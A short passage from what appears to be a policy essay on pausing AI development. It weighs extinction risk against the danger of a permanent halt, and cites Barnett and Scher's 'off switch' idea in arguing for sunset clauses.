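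Supporters of a halt can reply that humanity can recover from a delay but not from extinction. That is a strong argument for stopping when the danger is high, but it assumes that development can restart. An irrevocable halt with no end date could make the delay permanent, especially if a single approver could veto every relaxation. Barnett and Scher separate the ability to halt, which they call an "off switch", from the decision to use it. Governments could apply the same idea to ending a halt by including a sunset clause. They would risk ending the halt too early, but they would not have to predict at signing how long safety research will take.
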